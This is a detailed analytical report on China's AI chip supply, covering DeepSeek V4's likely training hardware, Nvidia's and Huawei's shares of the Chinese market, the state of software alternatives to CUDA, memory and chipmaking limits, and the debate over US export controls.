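An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite the export controls. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* adds that Reuters could not find out how the official had obtained this information. In December 2025, The Information had reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched and said it had seen no evidence of it.

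V4-Pro's training run was not large enough to require Blackwell chips. The model uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could have done it in a little over five months at the same speed, and a larger cluster of H800s could have done it sooner.

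Training V4-Pro did not strictly require Nvidia's chips either. A cluster of 8,192 Ascend 910Cs could do it in about 50 days at a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 34 percent. Huawei's figures for Pangu Ultra imply 10.7 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than V4-Pro, so Ascend chips had apparently completed a job of this size by April 2025. But Pangu Ultra is simpler to train than V4-Pro because it uses all its parameters for every token and doesn't need to exchange data between experts. Huawei's engineers were also using their own company's software. That may be why they could train Pangu Ultra around the time that DeepSeek failed with R2.

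Circumstantial evidence suggests that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek had long experience with them and, according to the chairman of the House select committee on China, had received extensive technical help from Nvidia in training V3. The public recipe for training V4-Pro on Ascend was very inefficient when the Shenzhen researchers began their work, and DeepSeek did not publish its main Ascend libraries until September 2026, five months after V4's release. It could have kept better software to itself, but Shen, writing in June after V4's release, still knew of no top Chinese model pre-trained on domestic chips. Epoch AI finds that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it.

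These facts make it likely that DeepSeek trained V4 at least mostly on Nvidia chips, but they do not show which ones. If it used H800s bought before October 2023, the run was legal and shows how long earlier sales can remain useful. If it used Blackwell chips in China, as the official alleged, someone evaded the hardware controls.

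## How far dependence on Nvidia has fallen

DeepSeek probably trained V4 mostly on Nvidia chips, but it serves its newer V4.1-Flash on Huawei's. How dependent a company like DeepSeek still is on Nvidia varies with the measure. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had about a third of the Chinese market by number of chips sold. Yet in October, sellers on China's unofficial market were asking about three times the previous year's price for a server with Nvidia's H200s.

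### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Share of sales | Differences in power between chips, and chips that Chinese companies use abroad |
| Share of installed computing power | Recent changes in buying, and how busy the chips are |
| Chips named in model papers | Companies that don't disclose their chips |
| Chips used for training and for inference | Most of the market, because few companies publish the split |
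| What buyers choose when free to choose | Most of China, where two governments restrict the choice |

Counting chips understates Nvidia's position. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) puts Nvidia at roughly half of the world's installed AI chips but as much as two-thirds of their computing capacity. If both figures are right, the average Nvidia chip is up to about twice as powerful as the average chip from other makers.

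A company's installed capacity changes more slowly than its purchases. If a company owns 100,000 Nvidia chips and then buys 50,000 equally powerful Ascend chips and nothing else, Nvidia's share of its purchases drops to zero, but Nvidia chips still provide two-thirds of its capacity.

Papers describing AI models are a biased sample. Shen listed five models trained on Chinese chips by June 2026, but Chinese companies have good reason to advertise such models and no reason to admit using smuggled Nvidia chips. The list is better evidence that training on Chinese chips is possible than of how common it is.

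The best available measure of dependence on CUDA is which chips buyers choose when they are free to choose, though price and availability also affect their decisions. Companies in China can't choose freely, so the closest measure there is how much they will pay for Nvidia's chips and how many they try to buy.

### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

The newest sales figures, from the research firm IDC, cover January to June 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the shares below and unit counts for Nvidia and Huawei. Dividing Nvidia's unit count by its share gives a total of about 2 million chips, which is used to calculate the other counts.

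| Maker | Share of chips sold | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| Others | 19% | about 380,000 |

Nvidia's sales were down 44 percent from about 1.2 million a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000. In an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share before the controls was about 95 percent. He did not explain how he calculated that figure, and he was lobbying for looser controls at the time, so a steep decline in share helped his case.

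IDC does not specify which Nvidia chips it counted, or whether they include the banned Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were as weak as the H20, they would equal about 100,000 H100s in peak arithmetic, compared with 678,000 if all were H200s. Huawei's 572,000 chips equal roughly 340,000 H100s, using Epoch AI's estimated average for Huawei's 2026 production. Nvidia could therefore have sold between a third and twice as much computing power as Huawei, or more if the count includes Blackwell chips.

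In May 2026, Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China's AI chip market to Huawei (CNBC, cited by Bruegel). Nvidia was still the largest seller by units in that half-year, so the remark fits its most powerful chips better than the whole market. Few H200s had reached China by then. Deliveries later picked up, but in the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of Hopper chips there, about 2 percent of the worldwide data-center revenue of $107.6 billion that Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports. Nvidia then halted the shipments without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne.

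Nvidia's unit share could still recover. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is about 1.5 times the number of chips all makers sold in China in the first half of the year. The order is worth more than $35 billion at list price. The cards run CUDA, so if Nvidia delivers them, three of China's largest AI companies will have a new reason to maintain their CUDA code. Alibaba placed its order even though its subsidiary T-Head designs AI chips.

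### Why the share fell

American export controls started the decline in China's dependence on Nvidia by removing one Nvidia product after another from the Chinese market. They explain less of the change in 2026, after Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies.

By then Beijing was the main obstacle. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy a limited number of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for inference. Beijing then began to license imports case by case. Each company's American license is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing requires most of them to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Chinese companies can still use those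 chips in foreign data centers, but sales figures for China do not include them.

In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Washington had licensed the sales and Chinese companies wanted the chips, so this case isolates the effect of Beijing's policy. Had the chips entered the mainland in the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share would have been 49 percent instead of 34 if companies bought them on top of their other purchases, and 64 percent if they bought them in place of other makers' chips. This estimate is crude because the stockpile may have built up later, but it suggests that Beijing's restrictions can shift Nvidia's share by 15 to 30 percentage points.

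A shortage of Nvidia chips also pushes buyers toward Chinese ones. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. The US ban on the H200 was already in force a year earlier, when an H200 server cost a third as much, so the ban alone cannot explain the increase. Demand for computing power has outgrown the supply that intermediaries can bring in.

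Chinese chips are scarce too, partly because Huawei cannot get enough memory. A company that cannot get Nvidia's chips may also fail to get Huawei's Ascend chips and turn to Cambricon or Kunlunxin. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks sold more chips than a year before, which is consistent with buyers taking whatever they could get. Some laboratories have begun designing their own chips. *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips* (Li, 2026) attributes this to growing demand for inference, the American export controls, and the limits of Huawei's capacity and software.

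Better software is the hardest cause to isolate. Nvidia's share had fallen a long way before Huawei's software passed its most convincing tests, the launch of V4 in April 2026 and DeepSeek's release of its Ascend libraries in September. Software therefore cannot have started the decline, but it does affect how much the decline hurts Chinese companies. If models ran badly on Ascend, Beijing could not leave 600,000 Nvidia chips in Hong Kong without holding back the companies it wants to promote. Bruegel considers Huawei's PyTorch adapter especially important because it lets developers keep the framework they know.

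### What Chinese laboratories still prefer

Beijing's rationing of Nvidia chips is good evidence that domestic software still falls short in training. Officials were willing to allow in some Nvidia chips for training while steering inference to domestic ones, which matches the engineering record on Ascend. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found the same division in July.

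The time and expense of moving training code help explain the preference. One researcher cited in *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), a summary of a South China Morning Post report, estimated that moving an established operation to Ascend could add at least 50 percent to a project's time and cost. This is one person's estimate, and much of the added time and cost should fall on a laboratory's first project, since later projects can reuse the ported tools.

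DeepSeek appears ready to move more of its training off Nvidia's chips. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. He expected Huawei to begin delivering chips for training as early as the fourth quarter. This shows only what DeepSeek intends to do, and the company also has to plan for being unable to buy Nvidia's chips at all.

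Together with the unofficial prices and the RTX order, this evidence supports Epoch AI's finding that Chinese laboratories choose Nvidia when they can. CUDA may not be their only reason, because an H200 has far more arithmetic throughput than any Ascend that Huawei sells in quantity. A developer might prefer the H200 even if the software were equally good.

### Google, Amazon and AMD outside China

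American companies can buy any accelerator they like, and several of the largest have moved much of their work away from Nvidia. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. Frontier models therefore do not require CUDA, even for training.

The contracts are large. Three announcements from October 2025 give a sense of the scale:

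| Buyer | Chips | Size announced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google TPU | Up to 1 million chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium2 | Nearly 500,000 chips in operation, with more than 1 million planned by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI | AMD Instinct | 6 gigawatts over several years, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 |

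These figures include planned as well as installed chips, and they do not convert neatly into market shares. A million Trainium2 chips, for example, have much less computing power than a million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Two weeks before the AMD deal, OpenAI had also signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts.

Software was only one consideration in these deals. Google and Amazon are investors in Anthropic as well as its suppliers. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million of its shares for almost nothing as the project meets targets, which works much like a discount. A buyer may accept weaker software if the chips are cheap enough or if Nvidia cannot deliver in time.

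Nvidia's prices explain why large buyers are the ones that leave. The company's gross margin was 74.8 percent in the quarter to October 2026, so a customer that spends $1 billion on its products pays about $750 million more than they cost to make. A rival needs a profit too, but if it charged 30 percent less for the same computing power, the customer would save $300 million, which could pay for several hundred engineers to write kernels and fix compilers. A company that spends $10 million would save $3 million, which might not cover moving its code. Anthropic's own engineers have written low-level kernels for Trainium since at least 2024, which most companies cannot afford to do.

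Bruegel argues that Amazon, Google and Meta still rely largely on PyTorch and CUDA to attract outside users to their platforms, because switching is too burdensome for most developers. Its source is a 2024 news article that predates the contracts above. The argument now fits ordinary cloud customers better than frontier laboratories.

Nvidia's data-center revenue has meanwhile risen 110 percent in a year. Its margin shows little sign that customers can easily switch to other suppliers, although a worldwide shortage of AI chips would also keep prices high. Alternatives have taken part of a fast-growing market without reducing Nvidia's sales.

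### V4's first 43 days on Nvidia and AMD chips

AMD is useful for judging software because its newest chips have specifications that compete with Nvidia's. The MI355X has more than twice the H200's 8-bit arithmetic throughput and two-thirds more memory bandwidth. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked how fast DeepSeek's V4-Pro ran on both companies' chips from the model's release in April until early June.

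V4-Pro ran well on Nvidia's chips from launch day, while AMD's MI355X generated only one or two tokens per second for each user. The MI355X could not yet use the model's original 4-bit parameters and needed a larger 8-bit version. Many operations had no AMD kernel, so they ran on slow general-purpose PyTorch code. AMD's serving program, ATOM, could handle only one request at a time.

AMD's engineers raised throughput more than 100-fold by day 26. Nearly all the gain came from replacing the PyTorch code with proper kernels, some in AMD's library and others in Triton and TileLang. They got the 4-bit parameters working, which reduced the data the chip had to read. They then added kernels for an operation that V4 performs in every layer, and the MI355X overtook the H200 for the first time, at least when serving many users at modest speed. ATOM, which had handled only one request at a time, could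 now handle 512 at once.

A hundredfold gain mostly reflects how bad the starting point was. The delay before each feature worked is a better measure of the gap.

| Feature for V4-Pro | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Practical speed on one server | Launch day | During the first month |
| Guessing several tokens ahead | Day 3 | Week 4 |
| Splitting the work across many servers | Launch day | Not working by day 43 |

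The last row is especially bad for AMD. On launch day, Nvidia's GB200 systems gave up to five times the throughput of a B200 setup in some conditions because the software could spread experts over many chips. In June, the newer GB300 systems outperformed everything else in the test at every response speed. Nvidia's software also improved during the same weeks. On the B200, vLLM went from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt, with no change in hardware.

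Nvidia's own engineers were responsible for only part of this lead. The developers of vLLM and SGLang had their programs working on Nvidia's chips from the start, while Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, had the silent bug. The bug came from a kernel built for models that represent each token with 4,096 numbers, while V4-Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers had removed the check that rejected the larger size without changing the kernel. On AMD's chips, vLLM was still far behind its Nvidia version in June. Shan and colleagues partly blame AMD for putting its effort into ATOM, which no customers were using in production.

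This record covers only inference on one unusual model. V4 introduced several new operations at once, so an older or more conventional model would probably have caused AMD less trouble. But frontier labs change their designs often, and a customer who has to wait a month after each release loses a good part of the time before the next one.

### Choice and compulsion

Outside China, closing the software gap takes roughly the same amount of engineering work however many chips a company uses. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI can do that work and have good financial reasons to, while smaller customers mostly stay with Nvidia. By Bruegel's figures, Nvidia still has up to two-thirds of the world's installed capacity more than a decade after Google began using TPUs. Better software alone has therefore produced a gradual, partial move away from CUDA, led by companies with their own kernel engineers.

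In China, government restrictions have forced companies to bear this cost whether or not it makes financial sense. Nvidia's share fell much faster as a result, but the fall is a poor measure of the alternatives' quality. A company that buys Ascends because it cannot import H200s has not necessarily decided that CANN is as good as CUDA. Orders and prices in late 2026 suggest that many Chinese companies would buy more Nvidia chips, especially for training, if both governments lifted their restrictions.

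Companies that are forced off Nvidia also have more reason to improve the software for other chips. DeepSeek's V4 ran well on Huawei's chips on launch day and badly on AMD's, although AMD sells more powerful hardware and has worked on its platform for longer. One reason is that DeepSeek gave Huawei early access but not AMD. DeepSeek also had its own use for the Huawei version. Shan and colleagues report that part of DeepSeek's service has run on Huawei's chips since that day. An American laboratory that finds AMD's software lacking can buy from Nvidia instead, so it has less reason to help AMD fix it. DeepSeek had fewer options, and the kernels it has since published for Huawei's Ascend chips make it easier for the next Chinese company to switch.

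## What software changes in the compute available to China

The useful work a stock of chips can do in a given time is the number of chips times their peak rate times their utilization. Software affects only utilization, but it can add a lot of usable compute, because a company with working kernels for Ascend can use chips that would otherwise be worthless to it.

Huawei's chips, for example, add to DeepSeek's computing power only if there is software to run its models on them. Minutes of an investor meeting, which circulated in July 2026, put that computing power at about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series GPUs, as Zhang reported in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Neither DeepSeek nor its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has confirmed the minutes. Huawei had also allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.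 Each has about half the peak rate of an H100, so with the necessary software they would add the equivalent of about 8,000 H100s, or about 40 percent.

### How much Huawei and Nvidia produce

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit rate by that of an H100, but uses 16-bit rates for the Ascend 910C, which cannot calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's because it makes about a quarter as many chips and its average chip is about a seventh as powerful.

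The estimate for Huawei starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because a shortage of it limits how many chips the company can finish. Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of HBM could support. The last column below shows the result of applying Epoch's conversion to each group.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
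| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

The smuggling figures are the least reliable. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. The total is more reliable because it matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's output reaches only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

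An earlier estimate was similar. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire assumed in December 2025 that Huawei would make 1 million chips in 2026, which gave it less than 3 percent of Nvidia's computing power. A deliberately high assumption of 2 million chips raised the share to about 4 percent. McGuire argued for keeping the export controls, but the higher assumption favors the opposing argument.

### What better software adds

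Both estimates use peak rates and leave out utilization. If all of Nvidia's 2026 chips ran at a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 40 percent, they would do as much useful work as 9.2 million H100s running at their peak rate. For Huawei, two possible values come from the Shenzhen researchers who raised MFU from 11.67 to 34.22 percent when post-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Ascend chips.

| MFU of Huawei's chips | Useful work, in H100s at full peak rate | Share of Nvidia's |
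|---|---|---|
| 11.67% | 103,000 | 1.1% |
| 34.22% | 301,000 | 3.3% |
| 40%, equal to Nvidia's | 352,000 | 3.8% |

Tuning the software nearly triples the computing power the same chips deliver. Without it, Huawei would have to make 4.4 million chips instead of 1.5 million to deliver as much. But most of the benefit comes from improving poor initial utilization, and raising utilization the rest of the way to Nvidia's level adds only another 17 percent. Even if Huawei's chips could run at 100 percent utilization, they would deliver less than a tenth of Nvidia's total computing power.

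The example shows how much software can matter, but it is not a forecast. The two lower percentages come from one training job on the 910C. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, which are meant for processing prompts. A company with thousands of Ascends would also probably not leave them all at 11.67 percent for long.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) offers another way to separate the effects of software and hardware. An Nvidia GB300 has about five times the raw arithmetic capacity of an Ascend 950DT, but in Cunningham's model it produces eight to ten times as much useful output in training. The remaining factor of 1.6 to 2 comes from low utilization, communication delays and time lost to failures, and better software could recover part of it. In inference, where memory bandwidth matters more, Cunningham estimates that a GB300 matches the output of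 only three to five Ascends.

A gain in utilization also happens only once. According to McGuire, the computation used in a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, the improvement from 11.67 to 34.22 percent equals about nine months of growth. After that, a laboratory needs more or better chips to keep up.

### What the comparison with Nvidia leaves out

Producing only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia does not limit a Chinese laboratory supplied by Huawei to 4 percent of an American rival's computing power, because Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents are spread among customers all over the world and no American laboratory has close to that many. According to McGuire, the largest AI data center in December 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. An H200 has the same peak rate as an H100, so on paper Huawei's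 2026 output could fill three data centers of that size.

But Huawei's output is also divided among many customers. DeepSeek's 16,000 chips are about 1 percent of it. In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, Liang guesses that the large internet companies had each received more than 100,000, and complains that China has far too many companies building foundation models, while the United States has perhaps three. China's smaller supply of chips is therefore split among more companies.

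The comparison omits other chips on both sides. American laboratories use Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as Nvidia's GPUs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power from Chinese makers, so the total for all of them would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's sales in China in the first half of 2026 add at most 678,000 H100-equivalents to that total, an increase of about 60 percent, unless they included banned Blackwell chips. That maximum would bring China's supply to about 1.8 million, twice Huawei's output but only 8 percent of Nvidia's. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November equal two-thirds of Huawei's annual output. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia had exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, they would have given the country more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

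Smuggled and rented chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put the number of powerful Nvidia GPUs smuggled into China in the tens of thousands, but that estimate dates from 2025. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek needs Huawei's chips less than the internet companies do, partly because it can buy some "noncompliant" chips. Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, within the limits Washington set in November 2026.

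Progress on CANN does not improve the performance of these Nvidia chips, which already have mature software. Chinese companies can get more performance from them with the kind of low-level tuning that DeepSeek did on the H800. CANN matters more to companies that cannot get enough Nvidia chips, and to those that want to move inference to Ascend so they can use their Nvidia chips for training.

### Memory and chipmaking tools

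Better software can make a finished chip more useful, but it does not increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei needs to finish the chip. The 96-gigabyte version of Huawei's 950DT, for example, needs four 24-gigabyte stacks of HBM. Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million smaller stacks before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smuggled HBM and on what Chinese manufacturers such as CXMT can make.

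Software can reduce how much HBM a job requires. Because serving programs can divide each request between the two versions of the 950, Huawei can build the 950PR with slower memory and save its HBM for the 950DT. New model designs that need less bandwidth would also help. But Nvidia's customers can use these methods too, and Nvidia is also short of HBM.

Epoch AI's longer projections start from Chinese HBM alone. On that basis, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output of nearly 100 million. The reasons for the gap change over time:

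| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Combined advantage | nearly 200-fold | about 100-fold |

China's memory makers catch up considerably in this projection, but Nvidia's chips improve so much faster than Huawei's that most of the benefit disappears. The projection probably understates what Huawei could build from Chinese parts, because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which provide more than 40 percent of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no further chips of this kind, although a severe shortage could change that.

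More HBM would raise Huawei's output but leave it far below Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

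China's limited access to chipmaking tools restricts how powerful each chip can be. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

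Huawei can make up for this with larger dies, but these are more likely to contain a defect. Suppose that 70 percent of SMIC's 137-square-millimeter phone chips work. With the same density of defects, only about 35 percent of dies the size of the 950's (400 square millimeters) would work, and 18 percent of dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimeters). This may be why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller. The smaller dies help explain why the 950 has a lower peak arithmetic rate than the older 910C, a limit that programmers can get closer to but can't raise.

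Huawei's long-term plan is also to change the hardware, by stacking layers of logic in a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, made with a more advanced process.

Liang also named production as the main obstacle, telling investors that the hardware and ecosystem of Chinese AI chips were fine and that "the only problem is insufficient production capacity," according to the transcript on the Chinese financial site Gelonghui. The remark became public in July 2026, but Liang made it on May 20, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. He expected the shortage to last through 2028 and perhaps to ease within five years.

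In context, the part about the ecosystem was a prediction. Liang said that DeepSeek would show within a year that Chinese chips were usable, and that AI-written code and the kernel language TileLang were quickly eroding CUDA's advantage. He estimated that using TileLang reduces speed by 1 to 2 percent. He also conceded that replacing Nvidia would be hard if Chinese companies could buy its chips normally. Liang was talking to investors, so he had a reason to sound confident. The transcript also contains mistakes. For example, he appears to say that DeepSeek trained V3 without Nvidia's ecosystem, which contradicts the company's technical report.

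Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA, but it agrees with Liang that production is the tighter limit. If Liang is right that the software problem is nearly solved, Huawei's chips deliver close to 3.8 percent of Nvidia's useful output, the figure in the last row of the utilization table. Further work on software could then do little to close the gap.

### Whether limited compute has held Chinese models back

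China's best models are close to the leading American ones, even though the country has much less computing power. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap depends on the test. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in cybersecurity. On a broader index of capabilities, Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months for open-weight models since January, which is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

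The gap has shrunk while the controls have been in force. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at almost ten months around the release of DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 and at 2 to 3.5 months for more recent models.

These comparisons may make Chinese laboratories look closer to American ones than they are, because they cover only models the public can use. Liang expected a small gap with current American models of similar size, but a large gap with a bigger model that an American company had not released. He estimated that overall DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies while using about a twentieth of their computing power. However, China also has closed models, such as ByteDance's, so its open-weight models may not be its best.

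Chinese laboratories might have caught up or moved ahead with more chips, so a small gap also does not prove that compute has made no difference. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, including in its paper on V3.2. Liang claimed that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions in Chinese ones. American companies rarely publish such numbers, so his figure is hard to check.

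By a rough calculation, DeepSeek could repeat the pre-training of V4-Pro in about two weeks with 20,000 H100s at an MFU of 40 percent. With the same chips, a model that used 800 billion parameters for each token would take almost eight months to train on the same amount of text, and DeepSeek would have no chips left for experiments or customers. Limited compute seems to have restricted the size of Chinese models and the number of experiments behind them more than it has lowered their test scores.

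Efficient design partly explains how Chinese companies build good models with few chips. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of only 48 billion for each token. Cunningham estimates that training it took about 10²⁵ operations, 33 times fewer than if it had used all its parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an earlier model than K3.1 Pro, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Efficiency explains less well why the gap with American models has narrowed, because American laboratories can adopt the same methods, many of which DeepSeek has published.

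Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, could explain more of the narrowing. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, an American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the smaller gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

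Distillation would be particularly useful where Chinese companies lack something other than chips. In one answer, Liang attributed all the differences between Chinese and American AI to computing power. But when an investor asked about post-training, he said the gap there came mainly from high-quality labeled data, which took time to produce no matter how much money or how many chips a company had. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it. Answers from an American model could replace some of that work. However, a company that learns this way depends on someone else having a better model, so distillation is more useful for following closely than for taking the lead.

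Imported chips are probably the most important hardware reason for the strength of China's best models. Liang reportedly said nearly all the machines DeepSeek planned to buy over the following months were Nvidia's. Cunningham finds that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. The strongest Chinese models are therefore weak evidence of what China could do without American hardware.

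LongCat-2.0 is better evidence for that, because Meituan trained it on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Meituan disclosed that each had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 and suggests they were the older Ascend 910B or a similar chip. Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 33 days. But the model performs at the level of smaller American models such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so domestic chips do not yet explain why the best Chinese models are only months behind.

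Software alternatives to CUDA have probably helped most with inference so far. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's business customers need 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and that 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips could process 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash. DeepSeek could then keep more of its Nvidia chips for training.

Training a frontier model on Ascend would take a much larger share of Huawei's supply. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of GB300s. With experiments and post-training, the project would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. That is 16 to 31 percent of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so China could support a few such projects at once, but not one for every company that wants to build a frontier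 model.

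## Whether to sell chips, withhold them or restrict software

Huawei makes so few chips that Washington's decisions about Nvidia's products still have a large effect on China's computing power. The same decisions may affect how many Chinese developers keep writing for CUDA. Supporters of selling think that keeping those developers on CUDA is worth the computing power China gains. Opponents doubt that the United States can keep them on it, whatever it sells.

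### The case for selling

When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). According to Quartz, he aimed to stay one step ahead of what China could build, so that its companies would keep buying. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, argued that American companies should take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

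White House officials similarly expected companies with powerful Nvidia chips such as the H200 to develop their technology in CUDA, which would slow Huawei, according to Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*. They also thought China would get too few H200s to compete with American cloud companies abroad. Both expectations could be right, because a developer can learn CUDA on one chip, while a cloud business needs many thousands. But a company with few H200s has to run most of its services on other chips, and its engineers have to write kernels for those chips.

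*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, bases its case on the difficulty of switching software. Moving from CUDA to Huawei's CANN can cause expensive delays, so developers who have moved may not want to move back. The paper contrasts CUDA's built-in support for PyTorch with CANN's built-in support for Huawei's own framework, MindSpore. Huawei's PyTorch adapter reduces that difference.

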